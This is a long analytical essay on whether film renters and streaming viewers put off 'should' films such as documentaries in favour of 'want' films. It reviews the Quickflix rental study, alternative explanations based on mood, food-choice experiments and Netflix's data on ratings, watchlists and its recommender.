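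Holding time also varies very little with the other things Quickflix recorded about a film, such as its genre, age and classification. The regression explains 52.94% of the variation in the logarithm of holding time. When the researchers replaced the score with all the separate attributes used to build it, the figure rose only to 53.01%.

### Discs returned out of order

To test for preference reversals, Milkman and colleagues looked for pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other. The first film had to have been higher in the queue, as evidence that the customer preferred it in advance. The second had to reach her at least a day before the first arrived back at Quickflix, so that she had a realistic chance to watch it first. They used no film in two overlapping pairs. This left 11,964 pairs from 3,079 customers, or about four each, and in 1,478 of them (12%) the second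 film came back before the first.

Customers returned a pair of films out of order 13.3% of the time when the first film was more of a should item than the second, compared with 11.3% when it was less of one. The difference is in the direction that present bias predicts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points, calculated from the raw counts.

When the researchers compared pairs within each customer and adjusted for the films' lengths, the difference fell to 1.3 percentage points. With a standard error of 0.7, it only just passes the usual test of significance. A second result is firmer. Each standard deviation by which the first film was more of a should item than the second raised the chance of a reversal by 0.8 points, with a standard error of 0.3. An earlier working paper by Milkman and colleagues gave the main effect as 2% and described it as "sizeable in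 magnitude". The published abstract gives 1.3% and does not call it sizeable.

The first film was more of a should item than the second in 6,019 pairs. An extra 1.3 percentage points means about 80 additional reversals among these pairs, or roughly one for every 40 customers over four months. The unadjusted gap of 2 points gives about 120.

The reversal went the other way in roughly 670 of the 1,478 cases, where the customer had ranked the film with the lower score first but returned the more serious film before it. Present bias can't explain these cases. The customer may have been in an unusually earnest mood, the post may have been slow, or the scores may have been the wrong way round. Such causes presumably operate in both directions, so they would also account for most of the reversals in the other group. If 11.3% is the reversal rate to expect without present bias, then present bias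 is needed to explain only about one in seven of the cases in which a customer put off the more serious film.

Errors in the scores would make this fraction too low. If the formula picked the wrong film as the should item in a quarter of the pairs, the measured gap would be half the true one, so a true gap of 4 points would appear as 2. Nobody knows how often this happened, but a quarter is a plausible guess because the scores capture less than half of what the raters saw in the films.

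Milkman and colleagues have another reason for calling their estimates conservative. In many pairs, the customer may have already watched the first film, or even mailed it back, before the second arrived. These pairs could hardly produce a reversal, whatever the films were, so including them lowers the measured effect.

They couldn't remove such pairs because they had no record of how long a disc spent in the post. They assumed one day for every journey, which they say is almost certainly too short. Assuming more days gives a larger effect, but it also limits the sample to pairs in which the first film was away from Quickflix for longer, which would bias it towards films that people keep for a long time. One day was the cautious choice for these reasons, although the estimate depends on it.

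This argument applies to the effect in percentage points, not to its relative size. Suppose customers had a real choice in only half the pairs, and the other half produced no reversals. Among the pairs with a real choice, the effect would double from 1.3 to 2.6 points, but the overall rate of reversals would also double, from 12% to 24%. Being a should item would still raise the chance of a reversal by about 11% in relative terms, as in the published figures.

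Even a doubled effect would be far smaller than the one in the 1999 experiment, where the lowbrow share dropped by at least 19 points between tonight's film and the next. But the two figures measure different things. In the experiment, choosing a comedy meant giving up a drama for that date, whereas a Quickflix customer who plays the comedy first still has the drama and can watch it later. She also recently placed the films in her house near the top of her queue, so she has already excluded those she would never get round to. A small effect also fits Cheung and colleagues' estimate of β, which implies that people should keep to most of their plans.

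Milkman and colleagues consider present bias the most convincing explanation, partly because the pattern in holding times weakened as customers gained experience, remained after adjustments for popularity, and matched the reasons most renters gave in a separate survey.

### Differences between customers

An average effect of 2% could come from everyone delaying serious films slightly or from a few people delaying them for weeks. To see how common the behaviour was, the researchers ran a separate regression for each customer with enough rentals. Of these 3,915 customers, 55% kept films with higher scores longer and 45% returned them sooner. The researchers did the same with reversals for the 818 customers who had enough of them, and 55% again showed a relationship in the predicted direction.

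Chance alone would produce a figure of about 50%. With this many customers, 55% is clearly more than chance, but the other 45% have records that show the opposite pattern. Milkman and colleagues suggest that the analysis gives a sense of what percentage of customers exhibit present bias. It's hard to see how it could, because the average customer had rented about 26 films in the first analysis and had only six or seven pairs in the second, so one misplaced disc could reverse someone's result.

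A rough calculation suggests that the 55% could reflect either a slight tendency in every customer or a strong one in a few. The standard error in the main regression implies that an estimate based on 26 films would have a standard error of about 11%. If every customer kept should items 2% longer for each standard deviation, random variation would hide the tendency in many of them, and only about 57% would show it, close to the 55% the researchers found. But they would also have found 55% if about one customer in ten had a tendency to put off serious films that was strong enough to show despite the random variation, and the other nine had none.

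These two situations call for different responses from a film service. If every customer puts off *Schindler's List* by a few hours, the service can't do anything about it and probably has no reason to try. But if one customer in ten has kept the disc for months, those customers might appreciate some help.

The separate regressions give larger average effects, two to seven times the main estimates. But they did not adjust for length or queue position, and they included only customers with enough rentals or enough reversals to analyse. The second analysis left out customers who never returned anything out of order, because the researchers could not tell from their records which films they put off, so its average is a poor guide to customers in general.

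### Differences between genres

Milkman and colleagues also ran the holding-time regression on the films' separate attributes instead of the combined score. The results show whether customers put off watching the genres that raters considered most worthy. The table gives the results for ten genres. An asterisk marks a figure that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Genre label | Effect on should-minus-want score | Effect on holding time |
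|---|---|---|
| Documentary | +1.95 | +1.1%* |
| Drama | +0.48 | +1.6% |
| Foreign | +0.34* | +5.2% |
| Music | −0.08* | +3.5% |
| Performance | −0.82* | +3.5%* |
| Action | −0.36 | −0.5%* |
| Science fiction | −0.67 | −2.2% |
| Comedy | −0.83 | −1.5% |
| Horror | −1.01 | −1.1%* |
| Anime | −1.07 | +1.7%* |

Some of this fits the theory well. Customers kept dramas longer than otherwise similar films and returned comedies and science fiction sooner. They also kept older films, which the raters had considered more worthy, about 1% longer for every ten years since release. Across all the attributes, the effects on the score and the effects on holding time had a correlation of 0.53. One set of effects therefore accounts for only about 28% of the variation in the other, which seems too low to support Milkman and colleagues' conclusion that their score captures the essence of what makes people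 postpone a film.

The main difficulty is documentaries, which are the abstract's example of should items that customers keep longer. Its example of want items is action films. Raters treated the documentary label as by far the strongest sign of a should item, with four times the weight of the drama label. Customers kept dramas 1.6% longer, so if they did this because dramas are should items, they would have kept documentaries about 6% longer. The estimate for documentaries is 1.1%, and neither it nor the estimate for action films is statistically significant.

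The study contains no good evidence that customers kept a disc longer just because it was a documentary. That doesn't prove they watched documentaries promptly. The estimate is uncertain, and it holds a film's other traits equal, so an old foreign documentary would also get the extra time associated with being old and foreign. Quickflix presumably also gave the documentary label to surfing films, which few people need willpower to watch, as well as to wildlife series and histories of the Second World War.

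Foreign films were the one genre that customers did put off, keeping them about 5% longer, or about 15 hours on a 12-day loan. The raters hadn't considered these films especially worthy once other attributes were taken into account, so a likelier reason for the delay is that subtitles take effort. One commenter on Farrell's post admitted to often rejecting subtitled black-and-white classics in favour of "bloody shlock" at the end of a long day, and to regretting it ever since.

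The effort of reading subtitles fits present bias reasonably well. It makes a film less enjoyable at the time, and a present-biased viewer gives that more weight on the night than she did when she filled her queue. If effort explains the choices, however, satisfaction during the film would be the more important half of the want/should definition, and customers would have been avoiding hard work more than self-improvement. The raters scored films on motives like duty and self-improvement, so their scores would reflect a film's difficulty only where the film also had a worthy reputation.

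Concert films and recorded performances raise another doubt. Customers seem to have kept them about 3.5% longer, although the raters didn't consider them should items and the figure for performances is not quite significant. People may well play a concert film several times before returning it, in which case a long holding time would be a sign that they enjoyed it. The rental records don't show whether a disc was being replayed or hadn't been watched yet.

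## Explanations other than present bias

Milkman and colleagues infer present bias from the order in which customers returned their discs, which requires three assumptions. The first is that a customer's queue shows which film she wanted to watch first, and the second is that she returned the discs in the order she watched them. The third, which is the hardest to defend, is that nothing affecting her choice, such as her mood or what she knew about the films, changed between queuing them and watching them. If all three hold, a customer who queued a documentary ahead of a comedy but returned the comedy first preferred the documentary in advance and the comedy on the night, and present bias is the obvious reason.

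### What a place in the queue means

A customer with three discs at home can watch them in any order, whatever their order in her queue. If she puts a documentary at the top and a comedy just below it, she will often have both within a few days, so she has little reason to think hard about which goes first. The documentary may be on top only because she heard about it earlier.

Careless ranking alone shouldn't make serious films come back late more often than light ones. But people may also list films to express who they are. A subscriber who thinks of herself as someone who watches documentaries might put one at the top of her queue without wanting to see it on any particular evening. If she then returned a lower-ranked comedy first, her record would look like a preference reversal, although she had never preferred to watch the documentary. This probably explains little in a rental queue,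 because an unwatched disc takes up one of her three rental slots, and she could keep the title on her list by leaving it at number 40.

Shared accounts are a bigger problem, because a couple's account can show a reversal even when neither partner has changed their mind. Comparing each customer only with herself doesn't help, because the "customer" is the couple. They would return serious films later if the partner who manages the queue also tends to have more serious taste.

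### Films that customers keep because they like them

A customer might return a documentary late because she loved it and watched it twice, lent it to a friend or spread it over several evenings. Milkman and colleagues tested this by measuring each film's popularity as the number of times customers rented it divided by the number of days it was available. If people liked should films more, popularity ought to rise with the should-minus-want score, but popularity fell slightly as the score rose (a correlation of −0.11).

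Customers also returned popular films sooner, but adjusting for popularity hardly changed the effect of the score on holding time. Among the 200 most popular films, the effect was over 30% larger. Adjusting for popularity also made little difference to the effect of the score on out-of-order returns, and that effect grew by nearly 80% when the researchers used only the 1,500 most popular titles.

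Popularity is a poor measure of liking, though, because a long documentary about a massacre may have few renters, all of whom think highly of it. The average customer rating is a better measure, and it had no significant relationship with holding time in the regression on films' separate attributes. An average doesn't show what each customer thought of each disc, but together these checks make it unlikely that people kept serious films longer mainly because they enjoyed them more.

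### Waiting for the right evening

Some people want to watch a documentary only occasionally, but want it a lot when they do. Suppose that each evening a viewer has a 20% chance of being in the mood for a documentary and an 80% chance of being in the mood for a comedy. She has both discs at home and watches whichever suits the evening. On average, she will take 5 evenings to get to the documentary (1 ÷ 0.2) and 1.25 to get to the comedy (1 ÷ 0.8), and she will watch the comedy first 80% of the time. Her preferences are consistent, since each evening she does what she would have planned for an evening of that kind.

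She also has a good reason to put the documentary at the top of her queue. If she rarely wants to watch one, she needs it in the house when she does, whereas almost any comedy will do on other evenings. Milkman and colleagues call this the film's "option value".

Changing moods can also produce a reversal when people choose a film for a fixed date. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, give an example with snacks that also applies to films. Suppose a comedy is better than a documentary by 1 unit on four evenings in five, and the documentary is better by 5 units on the fifth. On Monday the viewer doesn't know what Friday will be like, so she compares averages. The documentary leads by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so she plans to watch it. On Friday she has an 80% chance of preferring the comedy.

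They use the same numbers to reproduce the result of Read and van Leeuwen's 1998 snack experiment. Averaged across all conditions, the share choosing a healthy snack fell from about 50% a week ahead to about 20% on the day. Suppose 62% of people know a week ahead which snack they will want, and a fifth of them plan to eat the healthy one. The other 38% don't know, and all of them plan to eat the healthy one, which brings the total to about 50%. On the day, only a fifth of each group is in the mood for the healthy snack and chooses it. About 30% of people therefore switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way, even though nobody is present-biased. Reversals that all go in one direction are thus weaker evidence of present bias than they seem.

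Strack and Taubinsky proved a general version of this result. When there are two options and tastes can vary, observed choices rule out consistent preferences only if people who rank one option higher in advance always rank it lower when the time comes. They say their argument applies to both the 1999 film experiment and the Quickflix study. Quickflix customers returned 88% of the pairs in the original order, so their records fall far short of this condition.

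One might object that changing moods could explain almost any pattern, including people planning to watch comedies and then watching documentaries. Present bias predicts that people will plan to watch serious films and then watch light ones. Explaining this pattern by moods requires assuming that people are in the mood for light films more often than serious ones.

A tiny difference in how often suitable evenings occur could explain the holding times. If customers keep each film until a suitable evening, and we ignore time in the post, the average holding time of 12 days implies about 30.4 suitable evenings a year. For a film one standard deviation more serious, which customers keep 2% longer, the figure is 29.8, and a difference of less than one evening a year is easy to believe.

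The 1999 experiment is harder to explain this way, because people had to choose a film for a particular date and couldn't wait for the right mood. If someone prefers a documentary to a comedy one evening in five, choosing the documentary for a fixed date makes sense only if that preference is more than four times as strong as their preference for the comedy on the other evenings. If it's one evening in ten, the preference has to be more than nine times as strong. Some people may feel that strongly about *Schindler's List*, but probably not most.

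The same reasoning applies if the viewer is waiting for time or energy. A subtitled film needs full attention, which a parent of small children may be able to give one evening a week. Couples who only watch together have to wait for an evening that suits both. If each partner is in the mood for a documentary on 40% of evenings and for a comedy on 60%, independently of the other, they will agree on a documentary on 16% of evenings and on a comedy on 36%. They therefore agree on comedies more than twice as often as on documentaries, although each partner wants comedies only one and a half times as often.

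Heidhues and Strack (2021) show in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* how hard it is to tell sensible waiting from procrastination. In one example, people have thirty days to pay a parking fine, and the hassle of paying varies from day to day. One person has no present bias and another has a β of 0.8, and the range of daily hassle is slightly different for each. Their chances of paying on any given day differ by less than half a percentage point. More generally, Heidhues and Strack prove that if the chance of finishing a task never falls as the deadline approaches, an observer who doesn't know how the hassle varies can't learn anything about β from completion times. A rented disc has no deadline, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but a researcher who has only holding times faces much the same problem.

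New information, such as a bad review of the documentary or a friend's praise for the comedy, could also change a viewer's mind. This could happen with any film, so it would delay serious films in particular only if people had more to learn about them or usually heard worse news about them. People may have more to learn about serious films, since most already know what to expect from *Jurassic Park*. The records also offer slight evidence that enthusiasm fades. Customers kept a film roughly 1 to 2% longer if it had spent an extra 100 days in their queue, nearly the same effect as one standard deviation on the want/should scale.

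### Experienced customers and the renters' survey

Milkman and colleagues' main reply to the mood explanation is that customers seemed to learn. Customers with good reason to wait for the right evening should keep doing so as they gain experience, while those who are procrastinating might notice and correct it.

To test this, the researchers counted the discs each customer had rented since January. Customers with average experience kept a film 2.1% longer for each standard deviation increase in its score, compared with about 1.3% for customers whose experience was one standard deviation above average. The effect shrank fastest among the newest customers. The average score of the films customers rented rose slightly with experience, although not statistically significantly, so they weren't giving up on serious films. Out-of-order returns showed a similar decline with experience, but it wasn't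 significant either.

This analysis compares different customers with each other, as well as each customer with their earlier self. People who rent many discs have high counts throughout, so the effect would also appear to shrink with experience if heavy renters had always been less inclined to put off serious films. The researchers avoided this problem by running a separate regression for each of 1,900 customers with more than 20 rentals. The effect shrank with experience for 51.4% of them. The paper reports this result as significant at the 5% level, but a standard test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the evidence that individual customers learned is weak.

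Even if customers did learn, they may have learned about their moods. A new subscriber might expect to want a documentary every third evening and find, after a few months, that she wants one closer to every tenth. She could then order documentaries only before a free weekend and return them sooner, without any improvement in self-control. Milkman and colleagues' argument assumes that customers with consistent preferences could predict their moods accurately from the start.

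The researchers also surveyed people with experience of renting DVDs. They asked why, if respondents had ever rented a should film before a want film but returned them in the opposite order, they thought they had done so. The 121 people who answered could choose from three reasons:

| Reason | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| The want film was more appealing when the time came to choose | 64.5% | 78 |
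| They were keeping the should film until they were in the mood for it | 31.4% | 38 |
| They liked the should film so much more that they kept it longer | 4.1% | 5 |

Milkman and colleagues count the most common answer as procrastination. But someone who wasn't in the mood for a documentary could truthfully say the comedy was more appealing, so this answer doesn't distinguish present bias from a change of mood. They acknowledge a similar ambiguity in the second answer, which might come from present-biased people who wrongly expect to be in the mood later. Respondents also had to explain something they might have done months earlier, and the reasons they could choose from didn't include children, partners or a lack of time. The survey is most useful as further evidence that people rarely keep serious films longer because they like them more.

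Their final argument is that much other research has found present bias. Some of that research has the same weakness as their own. Strack and Taubinsky describe a person who plans to do half of a task in the first of two periods, but on average does only 45% when the time comes. The usual assumptions give a β of 0.82 or 0.67, depending on how quickly the work becomes unpleasant. Under other assumptions about what the person learns between planning and working, the same behaviour gives values from 0.15 to 8.17. A β of 8.17 would mean caring far more about the future than the present. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes the same point about Thaler's famous apple example, which resembles the choice between $50 and $100.

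### Tests that could separate the explanations

Strack and Taubinsky propose measuring how strongly people prefer one option, as well as which one they choose. A researcher could ask the viewer on Monday how much she would pay to watch the documentary instead of the comedy on Friday, then ask her again on Friday. Both times, she would pay at a later date, so that keeping her money isn't an immediate temptation. If her preferences are consistent, her Monday offer should equal her average offer over many Fridays, with any offer to pay for the comedy instead counted as negative.

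If the units in the earlier example are dollars, she should offer 20 cents on Monday. An offer of $1 would show that she values the documentary more when she plans than when she watches. The method assumes that her mood doesn't affect how much she values money, which is reasonable for small sums. The method still wouldn't separate present bias from overoptimism about how often she will want a documentary. To do that, the researcher would have to ask her to predict her moods and compare the predictions with her actual moods.

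A service could also vary the delay at random, so that a chosen film became available at once, in two days or in a week. *Temptation* (2024) cites research by Ned Augenblick, who found that present bias fades within three days and that most of the change happens in the first two. If present bias explains the reversals, people should choose far more light films for tonight than for two days' time, and about as many for two days' time as for a week's. If the cause is new information or fading enthusiasm, the shift should be more gradual. But this test wouldn't rule out moods as the cause, because people know how they feel tonight and can only guess how they will feel in two days.

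Recording people's moods would help distinguish present bias from changes in mood. On Monday, a researcher could ask a viewer what she would like to watch on Friday if she is tired, and what she would like if she isn't. On Friday, the researcher would ask how tired she is before showing her the titles, because seeing a comedy on the list could lead her to overstate her tiredness. A viewer with consistent preferences would mostly follow her plan for that mood. A present-biased viewer might choose a documentary for both moods on Monday and still watch a comedy on Friday.

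Demand for commitment is another possible test. A viewer who expects her mood to vary should want to keep both films available, while one who knows she is present-biased might pay to have the comedy withheld. But a present-biased viewer who doesn't know it would see no reason to pay, so a lack of demand is weak evidence against present bias. Some people also overestimate their need for commitment. Ek and Samahita (2022) let people doing a tedious online task pay for a chance to have tempting YouTube videos removed, and a significant share were too pessimistic about how they would perform with the videos there. In *Choice reversal without temptation* (Casari and Dragone, 2015), many people changed their plans during the experiment, but there was also demand for flexibility, which is hard to explain by temptation alone.

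### Later experiments with real food

The experiments closest to a proper test have used food instead of films. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, ran a free grocery delivery scheme for 389 shoppers in Chicago and Los Angeles. Shoppers chose from 20 foods a week ahead. When the groceries arrived, they got a surprise offer to exchange up to four items, and 46% exchanged at least one. The new bundles contained fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories. Later, 53% chose to give up the chance to exchange items.

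Of the people who had made exchanges, 44% gave up the option, compared with 60% of the others. Sadoff and colleagues suggest that people with the worst self-control are the least aware of it. But the same pattern would appear if some people's tastes vary more from day to day, because those people would exchange food more often and want to keep the option. Sadoff and colleagues tested and rejected the explanation that the exchanges came from chance variation in consistent preferences. Strack and Taubinsky reply that consistent preferences can still fit the data if each food is sometimes a person's favourite, as the type of model used in that test implies. They also calculate that stable differences between people explain only 4 to 11% of the variation in who switched to less healthy food, so changing tastes could explain much of the rest.

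In *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, Danzer and Zeidler (2024) had 73 people choose lunches in a Bavarian college canteen, both a week ahead and on the day, and made sure they ate the food straight away. On the day, people chose less healthy main courses but healthier desserts, and their whole meals were no less healthy than planned. Looking only at the main courses would have suggested that people had abandoned their plans. The same could happen with films if a viewer who swaps Friday's documentary for a comedy watches something serious on Sunday.

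However, people who turned down a chance to commit to their advance choices did show present bias within individual types of dish. Brownback, Imas and Kuhn also found support for present bias in a field experiment that recorded what people bought and ate. They measured each person's focus on the present separately, using two questions with real rewards, and the answers strongly predicted food choices. A film service could ask its subscribers similar questions and check whether the most present-biased are more likely to put off documentaries.

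## Watchlists and viewing logs on streaming services

Streaming services record far more choices than any canteen experiment could. But streaming replaced the disc rental queue with the watchlist, and saving a film to a watchlist means something different from queuing a disc.

### From the queue to the watchlist

A film can stay on a streaming watchlist for years without costing anything, unlike an unwatched disc from a rental plan. The website Film Detail quotes a 2006 *Newsweek* article in which Brad Stone admits to keeping the Brazilian crime drama *City of God* for 11 months on an $18-a-month Netflix plan that allowed three discs at a time. The disc took up a third of his plan, so not watching it cost him about $66. He finally sent it back and added it to the end of his queue again.

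Renting DVDs by post also limited what people could watch on a given night. Slate's *Land of No Return* describes an imaginary subscriber who comes home from an Antonioni film and moves the director's *La Notte* to the top of his queue. When it arrives, he watches the comedy *Anchorman* instead, and then *Ghost Rider*, leaving *La Notte* unwatched for weeks. He had queued all three films, so each evening he was choosing between titles he had already ranked. A streaming viewer chooses from the whole catalogue. If she saves *La Notte* and then plays a comedy she first noticed on the home page that evening, her preferences haven't reversed, because she had never compared the two.

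Xavier Amatriain, then an engineering director at Netflix, described another difference between discs and streaming in an August 2013 interview with *Wired*, summarised in Consumerist's *Wait — Tiny Netflix Elves Aren’t Responsible For Tailoring Watching Recommendations?* (2013). He said that queuing a disc involved a cost and a delayed reward, whereas someone who dislikes what she is streaming can switch to something else. Streaming viewers therefore have less reason to plan. Some customers suspected that Netflix preferred them not to plan. FlickFilosopher's *this is the most depressing interpretation of Netflix I’ve read* quotes the journalist Felix Salmon, who accused the company of a "key tactical decision to kill your queue" for people who only streamed.

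Streaming also changes which films people save. DVD subscribers had to queue both comedies and documentaries days ahead, but a streaming viewer who feels like a comedy can play one immediately without adding it to her watchlist. Suppose she hears about ten comedies and ten documentaries, each on a different evening. She is in the mood for a comedy on 80% of evenings and for a documentary on 20%. If a title suits her mood she plays it, and otherwise she saves it. She will play eight comedies and two documentaries, and save two comedies and eight documentaries. Her watchlist is then 80% documentaries and her viewing log is 80% comedies, although she watched what she wanted every night and never planned to do otherwise. A researcher who compared the genres in people's watchlists and logs would find a large gap here even though no preferences had reversed.

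### What a completion rate can show

One way to look for broken plans is to measure the completion rate, the share of watchlist titles that the user goes on to watch. This rate depends partly on which viewings a service can count. The film site Letterboxd, which had more than 26 million users in 2026 according to What's on Netflix's *Every Netflix Movie on Letterboxd’s ‘One Million Watched Club’*, relies on its members to mark films as seen. It can count a film that a member watched anywhere, but only if she remembers to mark it. Netflix records what its members play on Netflix, but not the saved films they watch on other services.

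A low completion rate may show only that saving a film is quicker than watching one. *A Real-world Dataset of Netflix Videos and User Watch-Behavior*, by Lall and Sivakumar, describes a sample of Netflix users in which the typical person watched 56 films in a year. If such a person saves one film a day and watches only saved films, her completion rate will be 15%, however much self-control she has. The rate also depends on when it is measured, since an unwatched film counts the same whether she saved it yesterday or three years ago.

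Even a very low rate of watching saved titles is no evidence of a want/should gap, because it doesn't show which titles people leave unwatched. Suppose a viewer has saved 100 titles, including 20 documentaries, and has watched 17 of the 100. All three rows of this table fit that total (the first gives averages over many such viewers).

| | Documentaries watched, of 20 | Other titles watched, of 80 |
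|---|---|---|
| Same rate for both | 3.4 (17%) | 13.6 (17%) |
| Documentaries neglected | 1 (5%) | 16 (20%) |
| Documentaries favoured | 10 (50%) | 7 (8.75%) |

The second row fits present bias, and the third shows the opposite pattern. The overall rate of 17% can't distinguish them. Separate rates for documentaries and other titles would help, but a watchlist has no ranking, so even the second row wouldn't show that the viewer had ever preferred the documentaries. She may have saved them in case a suitable evening came up.

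The same problem would arise with YouTube's Watch Later list or a folder of saved articles. Articles add a complication because some people save them after reading so they can find them again.

### What Netflix has said about ratings and viewing

Netflix has better records than anyone of what its members save and play, and its staff have often said, more or less, that the two differ. In its DVD years, the company had less data. In 2008 the *Slate* writer John Swansburg asked readers which Netflix disc they had left unwatched the longest, and more than 1,000 people replied. Flathead Beacon's *Netflix Regrets* (2008) reports that *Hotel Rwanda*, a drama about the Rwandan genocide, came first, with *Schindler's List* a close second. One reader instead named *Fracture*, an Anthony Hopkins thriller that had arrived before she became pregnant and was still unwatched after she gave birth.

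Mockingbird's *Must-See Movies, Stalled Netflix Queues and the Hotel Rwanda Effect* (2008) quotes Swansburg's conversation with a Netflix spokesman, Steve Swasey. Swasey said the company didn't track which disc subscribers kept longest, but he wouldn't have been surprised if it was *Hotel Rwanda*, and he admitted to holding on to a copy himself. The film was the tenth most popular rental among 8.4 million subscribers. With that many copies in people's homes, it would have received plenty of votes even if subscribers put off all films equally.

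By the time of the *Wired* interview, Netflix was recording every play. Carlos Gomez-Uribe, who was in charge of its personalisation algorithms, said that many people claimed to watch foreign films and documentaries often but in practice did not watch them very often. He added that people gave high ratings to films like *Schindler's List* but wouldn't necessarily want to watch one on a Wednesday night after a long day at work. Amatriain called many of the ratings "aspirational".

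Todd Yellin, Netflix's vice president of product, made a similar point in March 2017, when he told journalists that the company would replace its five-star ratings with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Variety reported him saying that members gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, yet watched the silly films more often. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings In Favor Of Thumbs Up* (2017) quotes him asking which was more powerful evidence, five stars for a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three for the latest Adam Sandler film, or the fact that "you'd watch the Adam Sandler movie 10 times more frequently". The question was hypothetical, and the "10 times" doesn't seem to have been a measurement.

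None of this is direct evidence of a preference reversal, because a rating is a judgement of a film, usually made after seeing it, rather than an advance choice. Yellin's example is consistent with present bias. In the earlier table, *Schindler's List* gives 10 units of satisfaction in total and *Jurassic Park* gives 8, so a viewer who rates films by their total would give *Schindler's List* more stars, but with a β of 0.5 she would still play *Jurassic Park* on the night. The example fits equally well with a viewer who watches eleven films a month and wants one of them to be a documentary. She watches the other kind ten times as often, but may still think the documentary was the best film she saw that month. A subscriber made much the same objection in a comment on the *Variety* article, saying that he or she would leave light television on repeat in the background but would watch something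 good only once, with full attention.

*Variety*'s summary might not describe individual members. For example, one member in ten might watch only documentaries and give them five stars, while the other nine watch only comedies and give them three. Documentaries would then have the higher average rating and comedies would get nine times as many plays, even though every member watches only the kind of film they rate.

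People can also be wrong about their own viewing when no worthy films are involved. Northeastern Global News' *The science behind your Netflix recommendations* reports another example from Gomez-Uribe. Netflix asked new members what would help it recommend things to them, and they said it should ask which actors they liked. Netflix tried this, with weak results. People presumably don't name favourite actors out of a sense of duty, so a difference between what they say and what they play is not necessarily a conflict between want and should.

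The switch to thumbs is even weaker evidence. Netflix's announcement, *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, doesn't mention documentaries. It explains that the stars confused members, because stars on shopping sites contribute to a public average, and that thumbs produced 200% more ratings in a test. Samuelson (2017), in *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*, reports that the test involved hundreds of thousands of members in 2016. Netflix also kept using the old star ratings to personalise its suggestions, which suggests it didn't think they were worthless.

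The account that best fits the want/should distinction comes from Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, a former Google data scientist, not from Netflix itself. CinemaBlend's *How Netflix Knows Its Subscribers Better Than We Know Ourselves* quotes him on why the company stopped relying on queues. He writes that people filled them with black-and-white war documentaries and serious foreign films, but a few days later wanted their usual lowbrow comedies. This claim is about advance choices rather than ratings, but it is second-hand and comes without figures. His conclusion that people were "lying to themselves" also goes too far. A viewer who doesn't foresee their own present bias sincerely expects to watch the documentary, and a viewer whose mood varies may be right to save it.

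Netflix still trusts viewing over what people say. Its report *What We Watched the First Half of 2025* (2025) calls watch time the company's "best indicator of member happiness", because people who watch more stay longer and recommend the service to others. This suggests that members who watch a lot are satisfied overall, but it doesn't show that a member most values the titles she spends the most time watching.

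### How the home page affects the log

Netflix decides which titles its members see first. Gomez-Uribe told *Wired* that people are more likely to play a title if it is near the start of its row, or if the row is near the top of the page. A saved documentary therefore competes with whatever titles Netflix has put in those positions that evening.

In *Don't Let Netflix Drive the Bus*, Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 regular Netflix users about their sense of control. These users often turned to Netflix to manage their mood, and its design encouraged them to watch more than they had planned and things they might not otherwise have chosen. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this is, and people may find it easier to blame the design than themselves.

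In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Aridor, Chou and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix, report an experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days between February and April 2025. Netflix froze the recommender for a control group at the start of the period. The treatment group received every update as the company released it, including changes to the model and to the weight it gave to plays, viewing time and thumbs ratings.

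By the end, the treatment group had watched 0.37% more hours than the control group, made 0.62% more plays and tried 1.2% more distinct titles. The share of visits in which the first play came from a recommendation was 0.5% higher in relative terms. The updated recommender showed people fewer of the most popular 5% of titles and more of the moderately popular ones, and their viewing shifted in the same direction.

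Netflix assigned people at random, so both groups had the same tastes on average. Their logs still differed, so a log depends on both the recommender and the viewer. The differences are small, but the experiment compared a mature recommender with a slightly newer version of itself, not with an alphabetical list. Aridor and colleagues mention a related estimate that returning to the main algorithm of ten years ago would reduce the number of days on which people play something by 4%. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* describes that work, which uses a model to separate the appeal of a title from the influence of the recommender. That work too finds the largest benefit for moderately popular titles with a strong niche.

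Aridor and colleagues also write that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing hours on Netflix. The figure comes from *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015), so it is more than a decade old. It may also overstate how much recommendations influence what members choose, because Aridor and colleagues define recommendations as the titles on the home page. A member who opens Netflix to watch a particular comedy and finds it in the second row may count as having followed a recommendation.

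Their model shows how the home page could produce something that looks like present bias. A title gives the viewer true utility, U, and a recommendation adds a bonus, b, which affects her choice but not how good the title is. The bonus represents the effort she saves by not searching. Suppose a viewer with no present bias values *Schindler's List* at 10 and *Jurassic Park* at 8 on both Monday and Friday. On Monday she saves *Schindler's List*. On Friday the home page recommends *Jurassic Park*. If b is 3, she plays it, because its total of 11 exceeds the 10 for *Schindler's List*. Her log is identical to that of the present-biased viewer in the earlier example.

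A recommendation could equally help her keep to a plan. On the night, the present-biased viewer valued the other film at 7 and *Schindler's List* at 6.5, so she would choose *Schindler's List* if a recommendation added more than 0.5 to its value. In practice, the home page's effect depends on what it shows, and Netflix trains its recommender partly on plays. If members play light films when they are tired, the recommender may show them more light films, and their logs will then contain even more of them. Aridor and colleagues sorted titles by popularity, not seriousness, so their experiment can't confirm this.

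The experiment shows that people can watch more titles without liking a larger share of them. People in the treatment group found 1.3% more titles that they watched for at least 15 minutes and gave 0.57% more thumbs up, but the proportion of their titles that got a thumbs up fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the better recommender led people to try titles they would otherwise have skipped, and that these were less to their taste. Anyone who reads the log as a list of what viewers like would give those extra plays the same weight as the rest.

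### Viewing histories from outside Netflix

Researchers outside Netflix can get viewing logs by asking members for them. Lall and Sivakumar paid 1,060 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to download a year of their Netflix history and upload it. The files covered more than 1.7 million films and episodes. Each person supplied the history of a single profile, which reduces the problem of shared accounts, although couples may share a profile.

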